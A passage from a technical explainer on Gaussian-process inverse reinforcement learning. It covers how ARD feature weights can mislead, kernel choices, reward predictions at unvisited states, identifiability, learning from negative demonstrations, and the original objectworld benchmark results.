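where ρₛ is the correlation between two states that differ only in speed, and ρₚ the correlation between two that differ only in police. If either weight is zero, its correlation is 1 and the variance is zero, so the kernel rules the reversal out. With β = 1 and both weights at 1, a change of −2 lies 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With both weights at 4, it lies only 1.2 standard deviations away. A driver who slows down only near police therefore provides evidence for raising both weights together. The weights do not reveal the rule itself, however: two large weights are equally compatible with a driver who likes speed and dislikes police independently.

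The regression results support GPIRL only by analogy, because GPIRL has no observed outputs and maximises over the rewards instead of averaging over them.

### What a large weight means

Levine and colleagues write that more relevant features receive higher weights. But a weight also depends on several factors unrelated to the expert's priorities, including the units in which the feature is measured.

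If a car-length is five metres, a weight of 1 on a distance in car-lengths gives the same unregularised kernel as a weight of 0.04 on that distance in metres. *Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration with Bayesian Committee Machine* (2026) lists adapting to input scales and weighing relevance as separate uses of these parameters, but a single weight cannot separate the two. In GPIRL, the units also affect the fit. The sparsity penalty log(Λₖₖ + 1) is 0.69 for the weight in car-lengths and 0.04 for the equivalent weight in metres, so the algorithm discards a feature more readily when its units are large.

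Cai's remedy is to rescale every feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting. For robot training, *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) considers either letting the human trainer set the scales in advance or normalising the inputs so that no tuning is necessary. Normalising makes the weight depend on how common a feature is. For example, suppose a yes-or-no feature needs a raw weight of 4 to reduce the correlation between "yes" and "no" to 0.135. After rescaling, it needs a weight of 1 if half the states have the feature, but only 0.04 if 1% of them do. A hazard that the expert always avoids could therefore look unimportant just because it is rare.

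The shape of a feature's effect also matters. In *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, Piironen and Vehtari (2015) built a test with eight inputs. The output was the sum of eight sine curves, one per input, plus noise. Each curve had a variance of 1, so that the inputs were equally important, but the curves ranged from almost straight to a full wave over the inputs' range. They fitted an ARD model to 300 points and averaged the results over 200 data sets. By inverse length-scale, the inputs with nearly straight curves ranked far below those with wavy ones.

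This is because a weight measures how quickly a function bends relative to its overall variance. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the slope of the reward along feature k has a prior variance of βΛₖₖ. A typical slope of 1 can therefore come from β = 1 with a weight of 1, or from β = 100 with a weight of 0.01. The smaller weight with the larger β suits a long, straight trend, while a reward that rises and falls within a few units requires the larger weight. If a driver steadily prefers higher speeds and sharply avoids police within two car-lengths, the learned weight could be small for speed and large for police, even if speed accounts for more of the driving.

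Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017) add in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* that the data determine the ratio of the length-scale to the overall amplitude much better than either one alone. The underlying proof concerns Matérn kernels, with observations becoming ever denser within a fixed region. In practice, as Cai notes, two fits with nearly identical predictions can have noticeably different length-scales, although the ranking is usually more stable. None of these studies involves inverse reinforcement learning, where the rewards are unobserved, but that difference gives no reason to expect more precise estimates.

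#### Features that move together

If two features have identical values in every state, the kernel depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 fit equally well. GPIRL's penalty is lower for the uneven splits (0.69) than for the even one (0.81), but it is the same for both uneven splits, so which feature gets the weight depends on where the search started. The learned weights then make it look as if only that feature matters.

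Features are rarely exact copies of each other, but they are often close. Levine and colleagues' highway features include the distance to the nearest police car in the driver's own lane, in the lane to the left, in the lane to the right, and in any lane. The any-lane distance is usually the smallest of the other three. The choice among such features makes little difference on the road where the demonstrations took place, but it can matter a great deal on a new road, where the features may no longer agree.

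ARD also assigns weights only to the features it receives, not to combinations of them. Suppose the features were the positions of the driver's car and the police car, and the driver cared only about the gap between them. Both positions would need large weights. With weights of 1, moving both cars forward by 2 gives a correlation of 0.018 between the old and new states, although the gap is unchanged. A full weight matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere would give a correlation of 1, but a full matrix has many more parameters and no longer gives each feature its own weight. Jin and colleagues address this dependence on the given features by learning a better feature space with a deep Gaussian process.

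#### Features that the demonstrations never test

The derivative of the unregularised kernel with respect to the weight on feature k is −½ dₖ² k(xᵢ, xⱼ), where dₖ is the difference in that feature between states xᵢ and xⱼ. If a feature has the same value at every state in the fit, every dₖ is zero and the demonstrations cannot affect its weight. Only the penalty and the small noise term in the kernel then determine the weight. For example, if every demonstration and every inducing point comes from a dry road, a weight near zero on rain is not evidence that the driver ignores rain.

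Variation in the feature is not enough either. Suppose half the demonstrations take place in rain, but no action can change the weather. A plain dislike of rain then can't be detected from the driver's behavior, just as the knight's bonus on dark squares can't be detected from its moves. The weight can reflect only differences in behavior between the two conditions, such as keeping a longer distance on a wet road.

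### Measuring relevance in other ways

Piironen and Vehtari accept separate length-scales, which often improve the fit, but object to using them to rank features. They instead fit the full model first and then, for each smaller set of features, find the restricted model whose predictions are closest to the full model's. The loss from leaving out a feature measures its relevance. In the test with eight sine curves, the average loss was the same for every input.

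This search over models takes a lot of computation, so Paananen and colleagues propose two scores that need less. The first measures how much the predictive distribution, including its uncertainty, changes when each data point is moved slightly along a single feature. The second measures how much the predicted mean varies as a feature takes different values that are plausible given the remaining features. When the inputs in the eight-curve test were normally distributed, each score was nearly equal across all eight inputs. When the inputs were uniformly distributed, both scores were still higher for inputs with wavier curves, but the differences were smaller than with ARD, which scored half the inputs close to zero.

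Cai recommends a related score, the average squared slope of the predicted function. For the sine curves, this score is less misleading than length-scales, but it still confuses rapid variation with importance, although Cai writes that it does not. Over uniform inputs from −1 to 1, a straight line with a variance of 1 has an average squared slope of 3, while a full sine wave with the same variance has one of 9.9.

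The variance of the predicted mean is the easiest score to use with GPIRL, because it needs only the mean reward function that the algorithm already returns. It still gives low scores to both of two nearly identical features, because fixing one leaves the other little room to vary. A feature can also affect reward without affecting behaviour, if it changes the reward of every available option equally. To measure its effect on behaviour, one can hold the feature constant in the learned reward, solve the decision problem again and count the states where the best action changes.

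None of these rankings includes a cutoff between relevant and irrelevant features. Cai describes a calibration by Linkletter and colleagues (2006), who add an artificial input that has no effect on the output and use its estimated relevance as a noise floor. In GPIRL, this input could be a random number assigned to each state. There would be little reason to consider a feature relevant unless its weight clearly exceeded that of the random number, though the comparison is fair only if both inputs are on the same scale.

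### Kernels for other kinds of reward

Different kernels favour different kinds of reward function. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, note that the kernel strongly affects the posterior and is hard to choose. Choosing one is harder still in IRL because there are no observed rewards to check the choice against.

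The linear kernel recovers the older methods. If the reward is a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and each weight wₖ has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance vₖ, the covariance between two rewards is

k(x, x′) = Σ vₖ xₖ x′ₖ, summing over features.

Fitting this model by MAP amounts to linear MaxEnt with a penalty of ½ Σ wₖ²/vₖ. The kernel does not correlate rewards according to how close their feature values are. With a single feature, the rewards at 1 and at 10 have a correlation of 1, since one weight determines both. This helps a lot when the reward is linear, but it is a handicap in the police example. Levine and Koltun provide both a linear and a Gaussian-process version of their algorithm for continuous control.

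Matérn kernels favour rougher rewards. They use the same weighted distance as the ARD kernel, r = √(Σ Λₖₖ dₖ²), so they also have one weight per feature. A common version is

k = β (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r).

At r = 2, the Matérn kernel's correlation is 0.140, almost the same as the squared-exponential kernel's 0.135. At r = 0.1, the correlations are 0.987 and 0.995 respectively, so the Matérn kernel lets rewards at that distance differ by about 1.6 times as much. The kernel exp(−r) is rougher still, with a correlation of 0.905 at r = 0.1. These rougher kernels can fit abrupt changes in reward, but they are equally rough everywhere, including where the true reward is flat.

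An additive kernel is a sum of one-feature kernels instead of a product, so the reward is a sum of curves, one for each feature. If two features contribute equally to the variance, two states with the same speed have a correlation of at least 0.5 however much they differ in police distance, whereas under the product kernel the correlation would fall to zero. The additive kernel makes better use of a small number of demonstrations, but like the weighted sum, it cannot represent the police rule. Additive Gaussian processes, which Duvenaud and colleagues introduced in 2011, can also include products of two or more features. As Cai explains, the variance assigned to each order, meaning the number of features multiplied together, shows how much of the function comes from interactions, which ARD weights cannot show.

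#### Rewards with thresholds

Many of the rewards in the GPIRL experiments are constant over wide regions and jump at a threshold. Discrete features are one way to handle these jumps. Levine and colleagues replace a distance with yes-or-no features for whether it is less than 1, less than 2, and so on. Two states differ by 1 in each feature whose threshold lies between their distances. With equal weights, the squared-exponential kernel therefore decays exponentially with the number of thresholds between them, which makes it as rough as exp(−r). Learned weights can remove the effect of every threshold except the one where the reward changes.

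For continuous features, Levine and colleagues instead bend each feature axis with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

wₖ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − mₖ)/ℓₖ)).

The centre mₖ marks the threshold and the scale ℓₖ sets how gradual the transition is. The warped kernel applies the ARD formula to wₖ(x) instead of x:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp(−½ Σ Λₖₖ [(wₖ(xᵢₖ) − wₖ(xⱼₖ))² + σ²(vₖ(xᵢₖ) + vₖ(xⱼₖ))]).

The σ² term applies only to two different points and carries over the position noise of the ordinary kernel. Here vₖ(x) is the slope of the sigmoid at x plus a constant sₖ. The slope is almost zero on the flat parts of the curve, so sₖ keeps some noise there. Without it, many points on those parts would become indistinguishable.

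Suppose the threshold for police distance is 2, with ℓ = 0.2 and a weight of 4. The table leaves out the noise and compares the warped kernel with an ordinary kernel whose weight, 2.88, gives it the same correlation across the threshold.

| Police distances | Ordinary kernel | Warped kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The warped kernel lets rewards differ across the threshold while keeping them similar on each side. It also makes the weights easier to compare. Every warped feature runs from 0 to 1, so without the noise, exp(−½ Λₖₖ) is the correlation between the rewards at feature k's two extremes, whatever the feature's original units.

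However, each feature has only one sigmoid. If a driver wants to stay between 2 and 10 car-lengths behind another vehicle, the reward has two thresholds on one feature, and a steep sigmoid can resolve only one of them. The grid-world reward in Levine and colleagues' tests has exactly one threshold for each relevant colour, so the kernel suited that task unusually well, although GPIRL still had to find the thresholds.

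The warped kernel is also harder to fit. With 20 features, it has 81 hyperparameters instead of 21. Levine and colleagues place Gaussian priors on ℓₖ and sₖ and gamma priors on mₖ, and they learn these hyperparameters together with the rewards. The search can get stuck when ℓ is small, because moving the centre then has almost no effect on distant values. If the true threshold is at 2 and the current centre is at 5, a small shift in the centre changes the warped value at 2 by about 0.07 times the shift when ℓ = 2, but by only 0.0000015 times the shift when ℓ = 0.2. A kernel stuck at 5 treats police at 1 and at 3 car-lengths as the same situation, so fitting it depends on the random restarts described earlier.

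## What reward is predicted for states the expert never visited?

GPIRL assigns a reward to every point in feature space, including points far from any demonstration. The reward at a new point z is always the posterior mean cᵀK⁻¹u, but how much evidence supports it depends on why the expert never visited that state. The state may be in the training environment, where the expert could perhaps have reached it but didn't. It may be in a new environment but have feature values similar to those in the demonstrations. Or its features may lie outside the range that the demonstrations covered, as on a road faster than any the driver used.

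### States the expert could have entered

In the training environment, the fact that the expert never visits a state is evidence about that state's reward. Suppose that in the earlier choice between options A and B, with uncorrelated rewards and a prior variance of 1, the expert now picks A all ten times. If the two rewards were equal, the model would predict five visits to each option, so the likelihood gradient raises the reward of A and lowers that of B until the prior's pull toward zero balances it. The MAP rewards are +1.06 for A and −1.06 for B.

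If we add a state C that no available action leads to, its expected and demonstrated visit counts are both zero. The likelihood therefore does not depend on C's reward, and the kernel alone determines it. If C is one unit from B in feature space and far from A, its reward is 0.61 × (−1.06), or −0.65. If C is far from both, its reward is zero.

As shown in the section on fitting, the reward at an inducing point is a kernel-weighted sum of the mismatches h between the expert's visits and the model's. States that the expert avoids have a negative h, and the kernel spreads this shortfall to states with similar features. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of inverse reinforcement learning for travel behaviour, gives the gradient for linear rewards as the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals the model expects. An avoided state then lowers the weight of each feature it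 has in excess, which lowers the reward of every state with those features, however different it is in other respects, whereas a Gaussian process keeps the effect local to similar states.

The evidence weakens as the number of decisions between the expert and the avoided state increases. Suppose an agent can reach a state only by taking one particular turn at each of several two-way forks, and the expert turns the other way at the first. With all rewards at zero and γ = 0.9, the expert's choice contributes −0.45 to h for a state just behind the first fork, but only −0.02 for a state behind the fifth. An expert who stays out of a district therefore provides good evidence about its edge but very little about its interior. The interior gets a low reward mainly if its features resemble those of the edge.

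The expert's avoidance of a state also limits how high its reward can be, but not how low. Ten choices of A over B have a log-likelihood of −0.07 if B's reward is 5 lower than A's, and practically zero if it is 50 lower. The demonstrations therefore hardly distinguish a bad state from a much worse one, and the size of the estimated gap, 2.13, comes from the prior, which favours small rewards.

These predictions depend on the transition probabilities supplied to the algorithm, which determine where the expert could have gone. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if the model omits part of the state, the learned reward can include the effects of the agent's beliefs and constraints. If roadworks closed a lane but the transition model treats it as open, GPIRL infers that the driver avoided the lane because its reward was low, and it applies that low reward to the next highway, where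 the lane is open.

Representing a low reward at a state also requires an inducing point near the state. The random extra states matter here because the states visited in the demonstrations, which Levine and colleagues recommend on their poster as a simple choice of inducing points, are unsuitable for this.

Unlimited demonstrations would be enough to distinguish the states the expert avoids from those it cannot reach. The MaxEnt model gives every action a positive probability, so the expert would eventually visit every reachable state. The states that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes as undetermined would then be only the unreachable ones. In sixteen short paths, avoided and unreachable states are both missing, and only the transition model distinguishes them.

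### New environments with familiar features

A new highway has no demonstrations, so the expert's absence from a state there carries no information. The prediction depends entirely on the feature values and, as Jin and colleagues point out, on the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. Levine and colleagues state that GPIRL can predict the reward for any state space "in the domain of the features". Qiao and Beling also present prediction at unobserved states as an advantage of their method for large problems.

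A state can lie within the range of every feature and still be far from anything the expert faced. Return to the two-by-two police example, and suppose that on the training road police cars appear only in traffic jams. The driver never has the chance to speed past one. The fit finds the three rewards it can learn: 0 at moderate speed without police, +1 at high speed without police, and 0 at moderate speed near police. With both feature weights at 1, the predicted reward for high speed near police is

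0.61 × (+1) + 0.61 × 0 − 0.37 × 0 = +0.61.

The true reward for speeding near police is −1. High speed and nearby police each occurred in training, but never together, so the model bases its prediction for the combination on what it learned from the open road. If the driver could have sped near police in training and had chosen not to, the likelihood would have lowered the predicted reward. The predictions would differ even if the driver visited the same states in both cases, because they also depend on which options the driver had.

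Gaps of this kind are common in high dimensions. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and a few dozen demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of them. Small weights on irrelevant features merge the combinations that differ only in those features, but they do not help when the demonstrations lack a combination of two features that both matter.

### Outside the range of the features

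Suppose the only known reward is at a single inducing point, with β = 1. The table gives the predicted reward at increasing distances from that point along one feature.

| Distance from the known point | Known reward −1, weight 1 | Known reward +1, weight 1 | Known reward −1, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 | +0.61 | −0.995 |
| 2 | −0.14 | +0.14 | −0.98 |
| 3 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.96 |
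| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.61 |

With a weight of 1, the prediction returns to the prior mean within about three units. Distant states therefore have a higher predicted reward than a bad known state and a lower one than a good known state, even though the expert expressed no view about them. An agent that maximises the predicted reward will leave a bad known state for unfamiliar ones, but stay in a good one.

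The return to zero also reverses trends. Suppose the rewards at speeds 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0.5 and 1. A straight line through these rewards gives 1.5, 2 and 2.5 at speeds 3, 4 and 5, while the Gaussian process with a weight of 1 gives 0.64, 0.14 and 0.01. The driver preferred higher speeds throughout the demonstrated range, but the learned reward falls beyond it. A linear reward has the opposite defect, because it makes every increase in speed equally attractive without limit.

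When a feature has a near-zero weight, the model predicts almost the same reward for an unvisited state as for a visited state that differs only in that feature. This is correct for motorcycles if the driver really ignores them, but it may be wrong for rain if every demonstration came from a dry road. With a weight of 0.01 on a yes-or-no rain feature, a reward of +1 for high speed in dry weather becomes +0.995 in the wet. The predictive variance is only about 0.01, so the prediction looks reliable even if it is wrong.

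In practice, the features often keep the predicted reward from returning to zero. Levine and colleagues' yes-or-no features stop changing beyond the last threshold, and their warped kernel flattens each axis in a similar way, so a state with police 10 car-lengths away can get the same reward as one with police 1,000 car-lengths away. Equal reward is a sensible guess for distance to a police car, but for speed it would mean that all speeds beyond the threshold are equally good.

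### Why zero is not a neutral guess

A prediction of zero ranks the unknown state against the known ones without support from the demonstrations, even though zero may seem to mean only that the reward is unknown.

Behaviour cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that adding one raises all values equally, so the differences between them stay the same.

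In the example where the expert chose A nine times out of ten, the fitted rewards were +0.77 for A and −0.77 for B. Rewards of 5.77 and 4.23 fit the ten choices equally well, as do −4.23 and −5.77. The zero-mean prior favors the symmetric pair, for which the penalty ½uᵀK⁻¹u is 0.6, compared with 25.6 for each of the other two. This affects how a third option ranks in a new environment. If its features are unlike those of A or B, its predicted reward is zero, which places it between A and B under the symmetric pair. It would rank last if the rewards for A and B were 5.77 and 4.23, and first if they were −4.23 and −5.77.

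Changing the constant used for the prior mean does not solve this. If the mean is m instead of zero, the whole fitted function shifts by m, including at distant states, so the ranking of states stays the same. The ranking depends on where the known rewards lie relative to the prior mean, which the demonstrations do not determine.

Where an unknown state's reward of zero falls relative to the learned rewards depends partly on how many alternatives the environment offered. When the expert always chose A over a single alternative, the rewards were +1.06 and −1.06, so zero was halfway between them. If the expert instead has nine alternatives to A, all uncorrelated, and again chooses A ten times out of ten, the MAP reward is 2.82 for A and −0.31 for each alternative. An unknown state is then predicted to be only slightly better than the rejected options and much worse than A, even though the demonstrations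 contain no information about it in either case.

The reward's level can matter even if all the states are familiar. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose a new environment has an exit that ends the task with a reward of zero. With γ = 0.9, staying forever at +0.1 per step gives a discounted return of +1, so the agent never leaves. At −0.1 per step the return is −1, so it leaves at once. If the training environment had no exit, its demonstrations fit both levels equally well.

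### How much behaviour can identify

The constant is the simplest shaping change. Shaping changes alter the reward but leave behaviour the same, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* counts how many degrees of freedom they have. With n states and k actions, a reward for every state and action has nk unknowns. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n unknowns remain free. In a 32 × 32 grid with five actions, there are 5,120 unknown rewards and 4,096 observed quantities, which leaves 1,024 degrees of freedom.

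*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that a reward can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly and still be uninformative. In the MaxEnt model, the logarithm of the expert's own policy is a valid reward. Every state has a soft value of zero under this reward, so an agent can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly without looking ahead. For example, if an expert driver brakes before a hill because a police car is waiting behind it, the log-policy reward treats braking there as good in itself. An agent with this reward would keep braking at the hill even after the police car moved elsewhere.

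The same paper proves that, for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Any of these rewards is therefore enough to compare driving styles on the training road. Predicting behaviour requires the true reward if the transitions or the discount factor change, and the transitions do change on a new highway.

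To select one reward from the family, an analyst has to add a condition. Econometricians often fix the reward of one action in each state. In Kang's example, a bus company decides when to replace engines, and the analyst specifies the cost of a new engine in advance. Kang calls this a normalisation because it does not restrict the preferences that the model can represent. GPIRL instead requires the reward to depend only on the state, which does restrict them. If a driver dislikes the act of changing lanes, no state-only reward is the true one, although some state-only reward may reproduce the driving fairly well.

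Where the restriction is correct, it can greatly narrow the possible rewards. In Levine and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can stay put or step in any of four directions, and the intended move succeeds 70% of the time. A bonus Φ could remain hidden only if all five actions led to the same expected bonus. Each cell would then need the same Φ as its neighbours, so Φ would be constant over the whole grid. By Kang's condition, the complete policy would therefore determine the reward of every cell up to one constant.

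Observing more than one expert can replace the restriction on the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that two policies for the same reward, under different discount factors or sufficiently different transitions, can identify even an action-dependent reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two experts are enough to do this, and shows that the constant remains unknown however much behaviour is observed. These results assume that the experts' complete policies are known, and they apply to states in the observed environments. For feature values that occur in none of those environments, the predicted reward still comes from the kernel and the prior mean.

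### Demonstrations of what not to do

Experts spend most of their time where rewards are high, so a natural way to learn about bad states is to ask someone to demonstrate them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2016) extended GPIRL to learn from such demonstrations. Their example is a car that drifts towards the side of the road and has to recover, which good drivers rarely demonstrate because they rarely drift that far.

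Each demonstrator i has a proficiency lᵢ between −1 and +1, which the user supplies together with the demonstrations. An expert has a proficiency of +1. A demonstrator at −1 pursues the exact opposite of the expert's reward. The leveraged kernel connects the rewards of different demonstrators:

k = cos(½π |lᵢ − lⱼ|) × kₛₑ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where kₛₑ is the squared-exponential kernel with one weight per feature. Two demonstrators with equal proficiency share the same reward function, because the cosine is 1. If their proficiencies differ by 1, the cosine is 0 and their rewards are uncorrelated. If they differ by 2, the cosine is −1 and one reward is the negative of the other.

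The inducing values u belong to the expert, and the algorithm uses the same zero-variance approximation as GPIRL. The reward of demonstrator i is then the expert's reward multiplied by cos(½π(1 − lᵢ)), which equals sin(½πlᵢ):

| Proficiency | Multiple of the expert's reward |
|---|---|
| +1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.71 |
| −1 | −1 |

In the MaxEnt model, a smaller reward means less consistent choices. A demonstrator with a multiple of +0.5 wants the same things as the expert but chooses less reliably, and one with a multiple of 0 acts at random and contributes nothing to the fit. The score keeps GPIRL's priors but has one likelihood for each demonstrator. The only change to the gradient is that each demonstrator's visit counts are multiplied by its multiple from the table, so a path by a demonstrator with a negative multiple lowers the rewards of the states it seeks out.

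With two options, negative demonstrations add nothing new, because choosing B under the reversed reward is as likely as choosing A under the original. They help when there are several bad options. Suppose three options have rewards of +1, 0 and −2. The expert chooses the worst one 3.5% of the time, and a fully negative demonstrator chooses it 84% of the time. If the other rewards are known, each choice provides information p(1 − p) about the reward of an option chosen with probability p. For the worst option, that is 0.03 from the expert and 0.13 from the negative demonstrator, while for the best option it is 0.21 and 0.04. The two kinds of demonstration therefore complement each other, and too many negative ones would leave the good states poorly measured.

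Lee and colleagues tested the method on 32 × 32 grids of coloured objects, modelled on those of Levine and colleagues. A cell has a reward of +1 if it is within 3 units of one colour and 2 units of a second, −2 if it is within range of only the first, and 0 otherwise. Two colours give 128 yes-or-no features. The positive demonstrations came from the policy for the true reward and the negative ones from the policy for the exact inverse of that reward. The score is the expected value difference (EVD), the true reward lost by following the optimal policy for the learned reward, averaged over eight runs.

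| Demonstrations | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraged, 10% negative | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Leveraged, 30% negative | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Leveraged, 50% negative | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| GPIRL, all positive | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Linear MaxEnt, all positive | 18.33 | 15.76 | 15.68 | 14.29 | 13.79 | 13.50 | 13.70 |

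Lee and colleagues emphasise that 160 mixed demonstrations (0.12) did better than 320 positive ones (0.17). This holds when 10% or 30% of the mixed demonstrations are negative. When 50% are negative, the score at 160 demonstrations was worse (0.23), and the method did worse than GPIRL at four of the seven sample sizes. The 30% mixture had the most consistent advantage, beating GPIRL at every size up to 320 and tying with it at 640.

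The differences are small compared with the apparent noise. With half the demonstrations negative, the average error rose from 0.17 to 0.43 when the number of demonstrations doubled from 40 to 80. Lee and colleagues give no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The nonlinear reward made a far bigger difference than the negative demonstrations, since linear MaxEnt's error never fell below 13. Negative demonstrations had a large effect on maximum margin planning, a linear method that looks for a reward under which the expert's behavior scores much higher than the alternatives. With 20 or more demonstrations, they cut its error from about 33 to between 14 and 20.

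The test was also favourable to the model, because the simulated negative demonstrators optimised the exact inverse of the reward. People who demonstrate bad driving probably don't. Someone who shows how to drift off the road may still brake for pedestrians, and the algorithm would count that as evidence against braking for them. Lee and colleagues note that failed attempts can similarly contain good behaviour, so they distinguish failures from negative demonstrations. Their experiments used only proficiencies of +1 and −1, so they did not test intermediate values or the effect of declaring the wrong proficiency. Oh's lecture slides include another example, in which a simulated vehicle learns to follow a track from "do's" and "don'ts".

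Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also ask the user to rate each demonstrator, but they treat the rating as a limit on how much reward the demonstrator loses. They keep every reward function that satisfies all the limits instead of picking the most probable one. A new demonstrator who visits new state-action pairs always shrinks this set if their limit is low enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of their discounted time on others, a limit below 0.2/50, or 0.004, is enough when the rewards add up to 1. A deliberately bad demonstrator would help little, because their limit would be high and exclude almost no reward functions.

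Kim and colleagues also object to likelihood methods in general, because these tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a shared mistake. They construct data sets on which the error of a MaxEnt model with a separate noise level for each demonstrator stays fixed, even as the demonstrations taken together come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. In leveraged Gaussian processes, positive proficiencies act as noise levels of this kind, so the same objection applies. The feasible-set method is itself ambiguous. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the analyst needs a further rule to exclude it.

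## How well did it recover rewards in the original experiments?

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL in two simulated worlds, a grid of coloured objects and a three-lane highway. They wrote the true reward for each world, so they could measure how well each algorithm recovered it. GPIRL did better than every earlier method they tried, especially when they moved the learned reward to an environment without demonstrations. Other groups have since repeated both tests, some with small changes. Their results mostly agree with the original on the grid, but one group did not find GPIRL's large advantage on new highways.

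### Scoring a learned reward

Levine and colleagues measured performance with the expected value difference (EVD), the score from the previous section. It is the true reward earned by the best possible policy minus the true reward earned by the optimal policy for the learned reward, so lower is better. Comparing the learned and true rewards state by state would be misleading, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

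Suppose the best policy is to stay in a cell worth 1 per step, which earns a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.9. If the learned reward makes the agent stay in a cell worth 0.4 per step, it earns 4, so the expected value difference (EVD) is 6. If the learned reward for the best cell is 3 instead of 1 but is still the highest, the agent stays there and the EVD is zero.

The EVD therefore measures choices rather than the accuracy of the reward values. In the training environment, even an uninformative reward can score well. For example, the log-policy reward from the previous section would have an EVD of zero there, although it just repeats the expert's action probabilities.

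The transfer test is harder. Levine and colleagues took each learned reward to four more random environments, with the same features but no demonstrations, and computed the EVD again. Their poster lists ten new object placements for the grid instead of four. They repeated every test eight times, so each transfer score averages results from 32 environments but only eight learned rewards.

Although GPIRL models the expert as noisy, the score is based on the deterministic policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Levine and colleagues chose this to avoid penalising methods that don't use the MaxEnt model. Doubling every learned reward therefore leaves the score unchanged, and the score doesn't measure how accurately GPIRL predicts the expert's consistency.

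### The rival methods

One of the main methods that Levine and colleagues compared with Gaussian-process IRL was linear MaxEnt. They ran it both with and without a Laplace prior, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

The other main comparison was with FIRL, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers, Levine, Popović and Koltun. As described in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), FIRL starts with a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones with "and", as in "fast and near police". It can therefore represent interactions between features, but it assumes that the expert acts optimally.

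The tests thus require a method that can represent the rewards and allow for mistakes in the demonstrations. Linear MaxEnt allows for mistakes but cannot represent the rewards, and FIRL has the opposite problem. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the tasks to be hard for linear methods. They also ran five other algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's projection method and maximum margin planning, but left them out of the plots because those did consistently worse.

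### A grid of coloured objects

The grid, called objectworld, has 32 × 32 cells and randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent has the five actions described earlier, and 30% of the time it does not move as intended. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2. It is negative in other cells within 3 cells of outer colour 1, and zero elsewhere. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

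In the continuous version, the features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner and each outer colour. With two colours of each kind, there are four distances, and the reward depends on two of them. The discrete version replaces each distance with 32 yes-or-no threshold features, for a total of 128.

The next table compares the positive and negative rewards, taken as +1 and −1, with a weighted sum of two yes-or-no features, one for each relevant colour.

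| Position of the cell | True reward | Weighted sum (weights −1 and +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Near neither colour | 0 | 0 |
| Near colour 1 only | −1 | −1 |
| Near both colours | +1 | +1 |
| Near colour 2 only | 0 | +2 |

The weighted sum is right in three cases, but it assigns the highest reward on the grid to an isolated object of colour 2, where the true reward is zero. Changing the weights only moves the error to another row or spreads it over several. FIRL can avoid the error with a single combined feature, "near colour 1 and near colour 2".

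Levine and colleagues gave the algorithms between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. With 16 or more, optimizing GPIRL's learned reward earned about as much true reward as optimizing the true reward function, and the learned reward also transferred well to new grids. Sixteen demonstrations visit at most 128 of the 1,024 cells, so GPIRL must have inferred most of the reward map through its kernel. Linear MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more demonstrations but still did worse than GPIRL. The Laplace prior helped MaxEnt, which suggests that distractors caused some of its errors, but it could not make up for the interaction missing from the linear model. FIRL learned an overly complex reward, under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal.

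In another test, Levine and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at 32 and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12. GPIRL remained accurate throughout, although the discrete version has 768 features with 12 colours.

The new grids have the same size, number of colours and rules of movement as the training grid, and differ only in where the objects are. Most combinations of the two relevant distances in a new grid therefore probably also occur in the training grid. The test shows that GPIRL can apply a reward to familiar features in a new arrangement, but it gives little information about predictions outside the range of the demonstrations.

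#### Repeating the grid test

GPIRL also far outperformed linear MaxEnt in Lee and colleagues' version of the grid. Jin and colleagues changed the distances in the reward rule and found that GPIRL clearly outperformed three linear methods, although its reward map was still noisy after 64 demonstrations.

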